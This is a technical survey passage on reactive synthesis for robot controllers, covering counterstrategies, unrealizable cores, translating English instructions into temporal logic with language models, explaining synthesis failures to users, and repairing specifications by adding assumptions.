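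Könighofer computes counterstrategies by reversing the synthesis algorithm. The environment wins from exactly those states from which the robot can't, so he takes the formula for the robot's winning states and negates it. Let Preₑ(S) be the set of states from which the environment has some input such that every legal reply by the robot leads into S. The environment's winning states are then

μZ. ⋁ⱼ νY. ⋀ᵢ μX. [ (¬goalⱼ ∨ Preₑ(Z)) ∧ Preₑ(Y) ∧ (assumedᵢ ∨ Preₑ(X)) ].

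The environment's formula swaps the least and greatest fixed points in the robot's formula, and also swaps "and" with "or". The X loop finds the states from which the environment can bring about assumed event i in a finite number of steps. The Y loop keeps the states from which it can do so repeatedly for every assumption while preventing the robot from reaching goal j. The Z loop builds layers of states. From the first layer, the environment can permanently keep the robot away from some goal. From a later layer, it can either do the same or force play into an earlier layer.

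Under the assumption GF ¬x, the doorway in the example is blocked infinitely often. States A (blocked, robot outside) and B (clear, robot outside) are then in the first layer, because from either state the environment can keep the doorway blocked forever. State C (clear, robot inside) is in the second layer. In C the robot is at its goal, but the environment can force it out by blocking the doorway, which leads to A.

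Könighofer turns the layers into a counterstrategy by giving the environment an order of priorities. The environment moves to an earlier layer whenever it can force that move. Otherwise it chooses a goal to block, if it hasn't already, and works through the assumed events in turn. The counterstrategy needs to store only which goal is being blocked and which assumed event comes next.

Counterstrategies can take much less time to compute than controllers. Könighofer made five unrealizable versions of a bus arbiter specification for six devices. Building the counterstrategy from the environment's winning states took between 7 and 316 seconds, while building a controller for the original, realizable version took about 53,000 seconds.

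A separate program can check a counterstrategy, however it was found. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which compares large reasoning models with synthesis tools, splits this check into one problem per assumption. Solving each one shows whether the proposed behaviour always satisfies that assumption while violating at least one guarantee.

### Dead ends and traps

A designer can read a counterstrategy directly or play against it in an interactive tool, but the counterstrategy may have hundreds of states. Raman and Kress-Gazit instead use it to supply the inputs that were missing from the unrolling.

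The robot in region r5 must both leave and stay put when it senses a person. The counterstrategy has a single state, in which the next input is "person" and the robot has no legal move. The program gives the solver that state, the next input and one step of the safety guarantees. The core consists of the robot's position in r5, the input "person", and the rules to leave and to stay put. One step is always enough because a dead end is a state with no legal next move. If there are several dead ends, the program combines their cores, so the list can be longer than any single conflict requires.

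The corridor robot has to get past r5 but may not be there while it senses a person. The counterstrategy has four states, one for each region on the robot's side of r5, and the next input is "person" in all of them. The program follows a cycle through these states, fixes the input to "person" at every step, and has the solver try to put the robot at the goal at step d. The core includes the rule about r5 once d reaches 9. For smaller d, it contains only the map, for the same reason as in the hallway example.

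Raman and Kress-Gazit suggest setting the depth to the greatest distance between two states of the counterstrategy. In their corridor example, that distance is only three steps, because the counterstrategy covers the regions where the robot is trapped but not the ones it can't reach. A depth of three would therefore produce a useless core.

The method for traps also needs a countertrace, which is a sequence of inputs that stays the same whatever the robot does. Some unrealizable specifications don't have one. In another of the pair's examples, a robot on the deck of a house has to reach the porch, either through the kitchen or through the bedroom and then the living room. It can't enter the kitchen while it senses a person or the living room while it senses a fire, and it never senses both at once. The environment wins by showing a person when the robot is on the deck and a fire when it is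 in the bedroom. A fixed sequence wouldn't work. If the robot knew a person would appear first and then a fire, it could wait on the deck for one step and then go through the kitchen.

Könighofer's quick search found countertraces for about 55% of his hardware test specifications, and for about 80% after he removed irrelevant parts. When Raman and Kress-Gazit tried to unroll more general counterstrategies, the solver often returned constraints that came from the counterstrategy instead of from the designer's sentences. In those cases, they test subsets of the guarantees instead of using the solver.

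### Searching through subsets of guarantees

This search keeps the assumptions fixed and relies on a property called monotonicity. If no controller can meet a set of guarantees, adding more won't make one possible, because each addition can only restrict the robot further. A controller that meets a set of guarantees also meets every subset of them.

The simplest search removes one guarantee at a time and runs a realizability check on the rest. If the rest is still unrealizable, the guarantee stays out; otherwise it goes back in. One pass is enough, because if removing a guarantee makes the specification realizable, it will still do so after other guarantees have been removed. Raman and Kress-Gazit apply this search to the safety guarantees once they know which goal can't be reached. It works for every kind of failure and doesn't depend on a depth, but it needs one realizability check for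 each safety guarantee. By comparison, most of their SAT solver calls took less than a millisecond, although in one small variant of an example each call took about a minute.

Delta debugging tries to remove many guarantees at once. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed it to shrink inputs that make a program crash. It divides the set of guarantees into two parts and checks each part alone. If one is unrealizable, the search continues inside it. If neither is, the algorithm checks what remains after removing each part, and if every remainder is realizable, it divides the set more finely. It stops when each part is a single guarantee and it can't remove any of them without making the rest realizable.

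Könighofer applies it to guarantees and outputs together. When an output is removed, the controller can set it to anything without breaking a guarantee, which eliminates irrelevant details such as a camera. One of his examples, recast here with lamps and switches, has four guarantees. The first three require lamps 1, 2 and 3 each to come on at some point, and guarantee 4 requires every lamp to match its switch at all times. The environment can win by leaving any one switch off.

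| Check | Guarantees kept | Lamps kept | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | yes |
| 2 | none | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | yes |

The result is guarantees 3 and 4 with lamp 3. The algorithm considers 20 subsets, but 14 of them are contained in sets already known to be realizable, so by monotonicity they don't need to be checked.

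Removing the seven elements one by one would have taken seven checks, so delta debugging gains little here. The gain was much larger on Könighofer's unrealizable versions of two hardware specifications: the AMBA bus arbiter and GENBUF, a buffer that passes data from several senders to two receivers. Delta debugging needed about 95% fewer checks than one-by-one removal and was about 125 times faster overall, excluding four specifications on which it ran out of time.

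Those four belong to a family of buffer specifications on which delta debugging does badly. For the version with 20 senders, it used fewer checks than one-by-one removal (220 instead of 369) but took longer (409 seconds instead of 97). A check can stop early if the specification is unrealizable, but has to run to the end if it is realizable. Delta debugging tested 134 realizable subsets, while one-by-one removal tested 50.

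### QuickCore and the lift

Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, speed up the search with the QuickCore algorithm, which treats the three kinds of guarantee separately. It minimises the liveness guarantees first, because realizability checks are usually much faster with fewer of them. If the specification is unrealizable without any liveness guarantees, QuickCore drops them all. It then drops the liveness assumptions too, because the environment must be able to win by forcing a deadlock after finitely many steps. Next it minimises the safety guarantees, again by delta debugging. It leaves the initial conditions until last. They don't affect which states are winning, so QuickCore computes those states once and then only has to test which initial conditions keep the robot from starting in one of them.

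Their example is a controller for a lift with three floors and a request button on each. The specification assumes that no button is on at the start, that a button stays on until the lift reaches its floor, and that it then goes off. There are nine guarantees:

- The lift starts at floor 1.
- It moves at most one floor per step.
- It doesn't move up unless some button is on.
- It answers each of the three buttons (three guarantees, such as GF (button 1 ⇒ floor 1)).
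- It visits each of the three floors infinitely often (three guarantees).

This specification is unrealizable. QuickCore first finds that the core must include at least one liveness guarantee, and keeps "visit floor 2". It then keeps the ban on moving up without a request, and finally the start at floor 1. These three requirements form a core. They conflict because, if nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave floor 1 to visit floor 2.

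### Finding every core

The lift has five more cores. All six include the ban on moving up without a request, so the table lists only their other members.

| Other guarantees in the core | How the environment wins |
|---|---|
| Start at floor 1, visit floor 2 | Nobody presses a button, and the lift stays at floor 1. |
| Start at floor 1, visit floor 3 | The same. |
| Visit floor 1, visit floor 2 | Nobody presses a button. Once the lift has gone down to floor 1, it can't return to floor 2. |
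| Visit floor 1, visit floor 3 | The same, with floor 3. |
| Visit floor 2, visit floor 3 | Nobody presses a button. Once the lift has gone down to floor 2, it can't return to floor 3. |
| Move at most one floor per step, answer button 1, visit floor 3 | Somebody presses button 1 once, so the lift has to go to floor 1. The button is still on when it arrives, so it can climb to floor 2, but then the button goes off and it can't reach floor 3. |

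Maoz and Shalom find all the cores with an algorithm called Punch. It finds one core, then removes each member of that core in turn from the full specification. If the remaining guarantees are realizable, they contain no core, so the removed guarantee must belong to every core. If they are still unrealizable, they contain another core, and Punch repeats the search there. This finds every core, because each of the others lacks at least one member of the first. In the lift example, removing "start at floor 1" or "visit floor 2" leaves the specification unrealizable, but removing the ban on moving up makes it realizable. These three checks show that the ban is the only guarantee common to all the cores.

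A repair has to weaken at least one guarantee in every core, because one untouched core is enough to keep the specification unrealizable. A designer who wants to change only one of the lift's guarantees therefore has to change the ban on moving up. To keep the ban, they would have to change at least two others, and the only pair whose removal works is "visit floor 2" and "visit floor 3". A designer who has seen only the first core might drop "start at floor 1" and find that synthesis still fails.

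Cores can also involve parts of the specification that people don't usually think of as requirements. Suppose an output b must be true at the start and must always equal a, where a is a Spectra monitor that starts false. These requirements conflict only because of the monitor's starting value. A program that minimises only the requirements returns a "core" that a controller could satisfy. Maoz and Shalom therefore treat each line of a monitor as another guarantee that the core may include.

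### How fast, and how many cores?

Maoz and Shalom tested the algorithms on 40 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots, written by third-year computer science students, and on 30 unrealizable versions of AMBA and GENBUF. The student specifications come from two collections, of 14 and 26. The table gives the geometric mean of QuickCore's running time divided by that of delta debugging, so values below 1 mean that QuickCore was faster.

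| Time taken by delta debugging | 14 student specifications | 26 student specifications | AMBA and GENBUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 s | 0.79 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| 0.1–1 s | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1–10 s | – | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 10–100 s | – | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Over 100 s | – | 0.015 | 0.20 |

QuickCore was slower than delta debugging in only two groups, where delta debugging took at most a tenth of a second, so the difference hardly matters. On the slowest student specifications, QuickCore was more than 60 times faster. It reduced the number of realizability checks by a median of only 11% to 20%, so most of the speedup seems to come from making each check faster.

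A typical core contained about five of some 25 guarantees. Of the 40 student specifications, 28 had more than one core, 14 had at least five, and four had at least a hundred. In the worst case the number of cores grows exponentially with the number of guarantees, so no algorithm can always list them quickly. Within ten minutes per specification, Punch with QuickCore found all the cores for 36 of the 40 student specifications, but for only six of the 30 hardware ones. Finding the guarantees common to all the cores takes much less computation, since it requires finding only one core and then running at most one check for each guarantee in it.

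The students had never written LTL before, and professional engineers may make different mistakes. Maoz and Shalom also didn't test whether seeing a core helps people understand why their specification fails.

### What a core leaves open

A core shows which guarantees conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Könighofer made one buffer specification unrealizable by adding a guarantee that the buffer must never store data. Minimisation reduced its 67 formulas to seven and its 15 outputs to three. Four of the seven formulas conflict: the buffer must acknowledge a sender's requests, it hasn't done so at the start, it can't do so without storing data, and it must never store data. The added guarantee is the last of these, but nothing in the core distinguishes it from the other three. The remaining three formulas are in the core only because the buffer could otherwise win by forcing the environment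 to break an assumption. A designer who doesn't know this might spend a long time trying to work out how those three contribute to the conflict.

Sometimes guarantees conflict only because the specification lacks an assumption. *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, by Raman and Kress-Gazit, gives the example of a robot that patrols a house for hazardous items and carries them to the porch. If it senses a person, it must radio for help and stay where it is. It must not be on the porch unless it is carrying something. The original specification is realizable because it assumes that the robot never senses a person on the porch. Without that assumption, a person can appear there while the robot is carrying nothing, and the robot must both stay and leave. The guarantees about radioing, staying put and the porch then conflict, although all three were acceptable under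 the assumption.

The same applies to the lift. All six cores include the ban on moving up without a request, but the mistake could instead be a missing assumption. If we assume that somebody presses button 3 infinitely often, the lift can meet all nine guarantees by waiting at floor 1 for that button, riding up to floor 3 and coming down again. The cores don't reveal this assumption because they contain only guarantees. They can still help to find one, and *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) generates candidate assumptions from the clauses of a core. A designer then has to decide whether people will keep pressing button 3.

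## Turning instructions into formulas and failures back into words

Only someone who knows the building can decide whether people will keep pressing button 3, but that person may not be able to read a formula or a core. Users who don't write logic need their instructions translated into formulas and any failures translated back into words.

### Restricted English and patterns

Early translators avoided most of the difficulty by restricting the English. LTLMoP accepts sentences from a fixed grammar, and each form of sentence has a fixed translation. For their hide-and-seek robot, Raman and Kress-Gazit write "seeking is set on whistle and reset on found_target". LTLMoP turns this into four formulas:

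- G (whistle ⇒ X seeking): the whistle starts a search.
- G (found ⇒ X ¬seeking): finding the other player ends it.
- G (seeking ∧ ¬found ⇒ X seeking): otherwise a search continues.
- G (¬seeking ∧ ¬whistle ⇒ X ¬seeking): no search starts without a whistle.

Someone writing LTL by hand could easily leave out the rule that a search has to continue until something ends it.

A grammar can't stop people from writing the wrong sentence, though. One line of the same specification reads "Always not been_found or not seeking", but the formula printed beside it forbids counting while seeking. The formula fits the game, so the mistake is probably in the sentence.

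Spectra's specification patterns work more like forms with blanks. Maoz and Ringert use the pattern "P becomes true between Q and R" for the rule that the forklift must never drop cargo at the station where it picked it up. They fill it in so that "not at a station" must become true between lifting and dropping. This makes the forklift leave the station, but this guarantee alone would still allow it to return and drop the cargo where it picked it up.

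### When the formula is wrong

A mistranslation can make an easy task look impossible. Suppose a user wants the robot to come to the porch when it hears a whistle. Raman and Kress-Gazit give the sentence "If you are sensing whistle then do porch", which LTLMoP translates as G (whistle ⇒ X porch). The X requires the robot to be on the porch at the very next step, but on their map the bedroom is two moves away. If the robot starts in the bedroom with the whistle already sounding, it has no legal move. Synthesis then fails, and the user might look for a blocked door instead of an error in the translation.

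Writing "visit" instead of "do" causes the opposite problem. LTLMoP translates "If you are activating seeking then visit all rooms" as GF (seeking ⇒ r) for each room r. The whistle sentence would likewise become GF (whistle ⇒ porch). This formula is realizable, but the implication is also true whenever the whistle is silent, so a robot that hears a short blast in the bedroom may set off and then turn back when the sound stops. If every blast is short, it need never reach the porch. The user probably wanted G (whistle ⇒ F porch), which requires a visit after every whistle.

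Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that an incomplete specification is harder to detect than an unrealizable one. An unrealizable specification produces an error, but an incomplete one still produces a controller, with no indication of which choices were left to the synthesis program.

In a more extreme example from Raman and Kress-Gazit, the specification tells the robot to keep visiting the porch and also to stay off it, and assumes that a whistle both sounds and doesn't sound. No environment can satisfy that assumption, so any controller satisfies the specification. Synthesis returns one with a single state, in which the robot stays on the porch forever. LTLMoP warns the user when an automaton has no transitions, but that check doesn't catch this example.

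### Translating free English

Language models remove the need for a grammar. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* that their robot system succeeded on 79% of complex instructions, compared with 38% for the other systems they tested.

More recent studies measure the translation step separately. They count a model's formula as correct if it is equivalent to a reference formula, which Spot can check. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated random formulas, used fixed rules to turn them into stilted English, and had three language models paraphrase the results. On the resulting 5,900 sentence-formula pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly and GPT-5.5 62.8%. Adding examples to the prompt raised these figures to 69.0%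 and 66.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while sentence length had little independent effect. When the propositions were coloured regions on a robot's map, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4% correctly.

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on three sets of instructions. They also built a translator small enough to run on a robot and compared it with small language models they had trained on the same data. The table includes the most accurate of these language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

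| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions about numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 1,992 sentences about colours, from Bayat and colleagues' data, with formula shapes absent from the training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% | 52.2% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 83.6% |

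The rover's commands are the closest to what an operator would type, although a language model paraphrased them. Each combines at most three requirements from eleven families of patterns. Even on these commands, Claude Opus 5.5 got about 17 of the 599 wrong.

The small translator answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions about the instruction rather than generating text. The questions include whether the robot must visit somewhere, which place, and whether it must avoid anywhere. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the answers select two patterns and two places, and a fixed rule assembles them into F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2. The result is always a well-formed formula, and translation takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi 5. The translator can't express anything outside its list of patterns, but eight patterns were enough for 674 of the 678 reference formulas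 in the first test set. For nested formulas, Schön and colleagues use a slower version that starts with the outermost operator and fills in one level at a time.

All these scores are meaningful only if the reference formulas match what people mean. One example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt pairs "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" with prop₁ ⇒ G prop₂. Without a G at the front, the formula applies only if prop₁ holds at the first step. Someone who tells a robot to stay outside from the moment an alarm sounds surely means G (alarm ⇒ G outside), but that translation would count as an error under this convention. The test sentences can be faulty too. Bayat and colleagues checked the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

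To guard against mistranslation, Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into English, which the user must confirm before synthesis. The check works only if the user notices small differences in wording, such as "next" where they meant "eventually". Bayat and colleagues leave the check's effect on the resulting controllers to future work.

### Asking the user first

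Some requirements have no single correct translation because the user left something out or wrote a sentence with two meanings. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by questioning the user before translating into STL. It handles vagueness first, using a fine-tuned language model to detect whether a time, a number or a logical connection is missing, for example because the requirement contains "soon" or "high". A second model, GPT-4o, then writes a question about the gap and rewrites the requirement to include the user's answer. These steps repeat until the first model detects no more gaps.

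If another detector then classifies the requirement as ambiguous, GPT-4o translates it into a formula several times, and the program turns each formula back into English with fixed wording. Differences between the English versions show which words have more than one reading, and the program asks about those words. Three raters judged that 94.6% of the resulting questions identified the real problem. The figure was 67.1% when GPT-4o compared the formulas directly.

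In Fang and colleagues' worked example, the requirement is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The program asks how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user chooses the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5),

where the square brackets give times in seconds. This doesn't match the clarified requirement. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the requirement is about x₂ between 100 and 130 seconds, but the formula restricts x₂ during the first 30 seconds of the run. "Decrease 0.5" has also become "stay below 0.5". The questions were good ones, but the translation step lost the answers.

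On average, ClarifySTL still did better than earlier systems. The table compares it with KGST, the best previous translator, which asks no questions, and with Claude 4 Sonnet prompted to ask questions. The figures are for a standard set of STL requirements called DeepSTL.

| | ClarifySTL | KGST | Claude 4 Sonnet, asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols that match the reference formula | 67.1% | 52.8% | 45.7% |
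| Sampled signals on which the formula and the reference agree | 82.7% | 70.3% | 63.2% |

Fang and colleagues call the first row "formula accuracy", but it measures the share of symbols that match position by position, so a formula with one wrong time bound can still score well. ClarifySTL leads KGST partly because it gets extra information from people. Claude 4 Sonnet could ask for the same information, but unlike ClarifySTL and KGST, it had no special training on STL data.

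Ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of STL answered the questions, which were about requirements from a data set rather than something they wanted a machine to do. The results therefore don't show whether someone who has never seen a temporal formula could answer as well, or would put up with an average of 3.7 rounds of questions for each requirement. A smaller test suggests that such users would need the help. Three computer science students with basic training in STL classified sentences as ambiguous or not with 72% accuracy, compared with 93% for the detector. GPT-4o had introduced the ambiguity in those sentences in the same way as in the detector's training data.

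### Learning from recordings

Users can also provide recordings of good and bad behaviour instead of sentences. GR1Mine, described in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026), starts with a GR(1) template whose parts are blank. A SAT solver fills in the blanks so that every good recording satisfies the specification and every bad one meets the assumptions but breaks a guarantee. GR1Mine tries single propositions first and moves on to longer formulas only when those fail.

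Kouteili and colleagues tested GR1Mine on 60 GR(1) specifications for hardware, using 20 good and 20 bad traces generated for each. GR1Mine found a realizable specification for all 60 within three minutes each. ATLAS, a general LTL learner, found 33 formulas, three of them unrealizable. On 60 specifications that don't have the GR(1) form, GR1Mine found 38 and ATLAS found 18.

These counts don't show that GR1Mine recovered the original specifications, because it only has to find a formula that separates 40 short traces, and many formulas can do that. In an example from Kouteili and colleagues, a developer hopes to learn G (a ⇒ F b), but an ordinary learner returns a ∨ ¬b because that formula is shorter and fits the same traces. Requiring the GR(1) form makes such results less likely, but it also rules out some useful formulas. GR1Mine allows only outputs in the robot's liveness guarantees,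 so it couldn't learn the Nemo task's formula GF (r1 ∨ nemo), which mixes an output with an input. A robot's owner would also need recordings of the robot misbehaving while its surroundings behave as assumed, and these may be hard to collect safely.

### From a core back to the user's sentences

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the first systems to do both translations. Users give a hospital robot assistant its tasks in ordinary English, and if synthesis fails, the system explains why in English. It traces the core back and shows only the user's sentences that it came from.

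The commands "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" are both reasonable, and the robot can obey both as long as the user stays out of the kitchen. But no controller can guarantee both, because nothing in the specification prevents the user from going in. Most people would probably recognise the problem if they were shown just these two sentences from a long list of orders.

Listing the user's sentences that contribute to a failure is less helpful when part of the cause isn't in any of them. In the whistle example, the robot fails because the bedroom is two moves from the porch. That fact comes from the map, which LTLMoP translates automatically. The list would contain the whistle command and perhaps the starting position, both of which look harmless.

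Lignos, Raman and colleagues later added explanations of the robot's actions as it carries out a task, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) uses dialogue with the user when synthesis fails, since the inconsistency may come from an ambiguous instruction. That would suit the whistle example, where the right response is to ask what the user meant by "do porch".

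### Playing the robot

Some users may see which sentences conflict and still not believe that the task is impossible. For a deadlock, a program can show them a short series of events that leaves the robot without a legal move. A livelock never reaches such a point, and showing that every route fails could take a great many examples, so Raman and Kress-Gazit let the user play as the robot and try to complete the task.

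In their game, the user plays the robot and the counterstrategy plays the environment. At each step, LTLMoP shows the new sensor readings, and the user clicks on a region of the map and switches actions on or off. Regions the robot can't legally enter are black. For the robot that has to get from the deck to the porch, the kitchen goes black first. When the user moves to the bedroom, the living room goes black instead, and when the user returns to the deck, the game is back where it started. After one or two rounds, most players would presumably see that they can't win. The hide-and-seek game ends at once with the message "Checkmate: no possible system moves".

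A black region shows that a move is illegal but not why, so the English-language version of the game also displays the sentence that forbids it. In the hospital example, the user's character walks into the kitchen and stays there. When the player tries to follow, the program blocks the move and displays "Avoid the kitchen". The player can stay outside indefinitely, but then never carries out "Follow me".

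### Condensed counterstrategies in Spectra

A game shows one line of play at a time, which may not be enough for an engineer who wants to understand the whole counterstrategy. Reading it directly is often impractical, because Kuvent and colleagues found that counterstrategies often have thousands of states. Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017), in *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications*, developed a condensed version, the JVTS, which is now part of the Spectra tools. ("Justice" is another word for the liveness conditions in GR(1).)

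The JVTS represents the counterstrategy symbolically and labels it with invariants, which are conditions that stay true throughout part of the play. In the corridor example, the robot's exact position does not affect the outcome, so the single condition "a person is in view and the robot has not passed r5" describes all four states of the counterstrategy. An engineer can also play against the JVTS, either through these conditions or one concrete state at a time.

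Kuvent and colleagues tested the JVTS on 14 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots and on standard benchmarks. In most cases it was much smaller than the ordinary counterstrategy, and computing it was orders of magnitude faster because the program doesn't list individual states. Its invariants are still formulas, so the display is for engineers, not the user in the hospital.

### Do explanations help?

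There is very little evidence from users. Raman and Kress-Gazit support their highlighting and their game with worked examples, and the hospital paper by Raman and colleagues also uses worked examples. Kuvent and colleagues measured size and computing time. Fang and colleagues involved people, but they tested questions asked before translation, not explanations of a failed synthesis, and their main participants were already experts.

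A direct test would compare how often and how quickly people find a good repair for the same unrealizable specifications when given different kinds of help, such as a bare error message, a core in English, or the game. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the game teaches people more than a list of sentences does, or how many sentences a core can contain before it stops being useful.

Such a test would also have to check what people do with an explanation. A user can make the hospital task possible in seconds by deleting "Avoid the kitchen", but that may be the wrong repair if there was a good reason to keep the robot out.

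## Repairing the specification: adding assumptions or relaxing requirements

The hospital robot's designer could keep both orders and assume that the user never goes into the kitchen, instead of deleting "Avoid the kitchen". Apart from repairs that give the robot new skills, every repair of an unrealizable specification strengthens the assumptions about the environment, relaxes the requirements on the robot, or does both.

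If the user walks into the kitchen after all, the added assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. If the designer relaxes a requirement instead, the proof holds for every user but covers less than the designer wanted. Software can generate both kinds of repair, and much of the research is about keeping the changes small.

### Mining assumptions from a counterstrategy

An assumption that forbids the environment's behaviour in a counterstrategy eliminates that counterstrategy, and if the environment has no other way to win, the specification becomes realizable. Li, Dworkin and Seshia built a repair method on this idea in 2011. As Alur and colleagues describe it, the designer writes templates (formulas with blanks for propositions), and the program fills in the blanks in every possible way. When it finds a formula that the counterstrategy satisfies, it adds the formula's negation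 as an assumption. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of propositions, and the counterstrategy may satisfy only a few of them.

Alur and colleagues derive the candidates from the counterstrategy itself:

1. Compute a counterstrategy and reduce it to a graph of states and transitions.
2. Find patterns that hold on every path through the graph. A pattern can have the form F ψ (the path reaches one of certain states), FG ψ (the path ends up staying among certain states) or F (ψ₁ ∧ X ψ₂) (the path makes a certain kind of move).
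3. Replace each state in the pattern with the inputs that the environment chooses there, keeping only the inputs that the designer thinks are relevant.
4. Negate the result. This gives candidates of the form G ¬ψ, GF ¬ψ and G (ψ₁ ⇒ X ¬ψ₂), all of which GR(1) allows.
5. Discard candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, add one of the others, and check realizability. If there is still no controller, compute a counterstrategy for the new specification and repeat.

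The second step needs only simple graph searches. For example, to test whether every path reaches a given set of states, the program deletes those states and checks whether an endless path from the start remains. The designer limits the number of rounds, so the search can miss a repair that exists.

The check for contradictions in the last step is essential because contradictory assumptions, such as G person and G ¬person, would make any task realizable and the repaired specification worthless.

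### The corridor robot

In the counterstrategy that keeps the corridor robot from passing r5, the input is "person" in every state. The three patterns therefore produce three candidates:

| Pattern in the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FG person | GF ¬person | The view is clear infinitely often. |
| F (person ∧ X person) | G (person ⇒ X ¬person) | Nobody is in view for two steps in a row. |
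| F person | G ¬person | Nobody is ever in view. |

Any of these assumptions makes the task realizable, so one round is enough. Each assumption in the table implies the one above it, so GF ¬person is the weakest and G ¬person is the strongest.

The difference matters most when the assumption turns out to be false. Under GF ¬person, a robot whose view never clears waits beside r5 forever and never reaches its goal. It still never enters r5 while a person is in view, because its safety guarantees hold even when a liveness assumption is false. Under G ¬person, the controller doesn't need to respond to people. If someone appears while the robot is in r5, the assumption is violated and the specification no longer requires the robot to leave.

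### Several rounds, and how well it works

One assumption is often not enough. In an example that Alur and colleagues take from Li, Dworkin and Seshia, a device must eventually grant every request and must issue a valid grant infinitely often. It must not grant anything in the step after a grant or a "clear" signal, and a grant isn't valid while "clear" is on. The environment can win by keeping both "request" and "clear" on forever. Assuming that "request" is off infinitely often rules this out, but the environment can still win by switching "request" on and off while "clear" stays on.

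After another round, the search finds several repairs. Two of them ban the "clear" signal, at least from the second step on, so the device works only if nobody uses that input. A less drastic repair assumes that "request" is off infinitely often and that "clear" is never on while "request" is off or at the following step.

The designer's choice of inputs also affects the repairs, because using fewer inputs gives shorter formulas but stronger assumptions. If both signals are available, one candidate assumption is that "clear" never comes without a request. If only "clear" is available, the same pattern produces the assumption that "clear" never comes at all.

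Alur and colleagues tested the method on two specifications, including the one for the lift that can't visit every floor if nobody presses a button. For the lift, the program generated three candidate assumptions, one of which contradicted the existing ones. The other two were that somebody presses a button infinitely often, and that whenever no button is on, one is on at the next step. They consider the first of these two more reasonable. A template with three blanks would have produced eight candidates, only one of which fits the counterstrategy.

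The other was the AMBA bus arbiter, from which they removed the assumption that the "ready" signal is on infinitely often. The program recovered this assumption from the first counterstrategy, after generating five candidates. The problem was easier than a designer would usually face, because "ready" was the only input they allowed in liveness assumptions. Another repair in the output assumed that one device never requests the bus after the first step.

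Larger specifications are harder to repair. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a later implementation of the algorithm on 11 GR(1) specifications. The implementation found repairs for six and reached the ten-minute time limit on each of the other five, which were all students' robot specifications.

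### What counts as a minimal assumption?

Alur and colleagues prove that their candidates are the weakest of each form for the chosen inputs. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann had a more general aim in 2008. According to Alur and colleagues, the 2008 algorithm accepts any LTL specification and looks for a minimal assumption that constrains only the environment. A minimal assumption is as weak as possible, meaning that it rules out as little of the environment's behaviour as it can, even if its formula is long.

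By that standard, even GF ¬person is too strong. The corridor robot only has to pass r5 once, because it can stay at the goal afterwards. One step with r5 clear would be enough, provided it comes after the robot has had time to reach the region next to r5. This assumption is weaker but more awkward to state, because it depends on how long the robot takes to get there.

The 2008 algorithm can have the same drawback on a larger scale. It produces a Büchi automaton, which may have no equivalent LTL formula and can be hard for designers to understand. Alur and colleagues accept somewhat stronger assumptions in exchange for formulas that people can check. Even the weakest assumption may not be what the designer had in mind, because an assumption can be logically weak and still not match what happens in a particular building.

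### When the robot can't stop in time

Some specifications are realizable on the map but not for a particular robot. On the map, the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring region at every step, but a heavy robot needs time to brake. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that revises such specifications to suit the robot's dynamics.

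In one example, a robot has to visit two rooms with a door between them and must avoid the door when it is closed. The specification assumes that the door is open infinitely often. This assumption is enough for planning on the map, but a heavy robot can't stop if the door closes just as it arrives. One repair is to assume that the door never closes while the robot is within a metre of it.

To find such repairs, the program divides the robot's possible positions and velocities into a grid and works out which cells each motor command could lead to. The grid is approximate, so a command may have several possible results, and the program lets the environment choose among them. A state is in Pre(S) if, for every input, the robot has a command whose possible results are all in S.

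If the robot can't win this game, the program computes a counterstrategy. It first deals with deadlocks, states where the robot has no legal move, by adding safety assumptions and guarantees that keep play away from them. When it finds a counterstrategy without deadlocks, it adds liveness assumptions to break the cycles that keep the robot from its goals.

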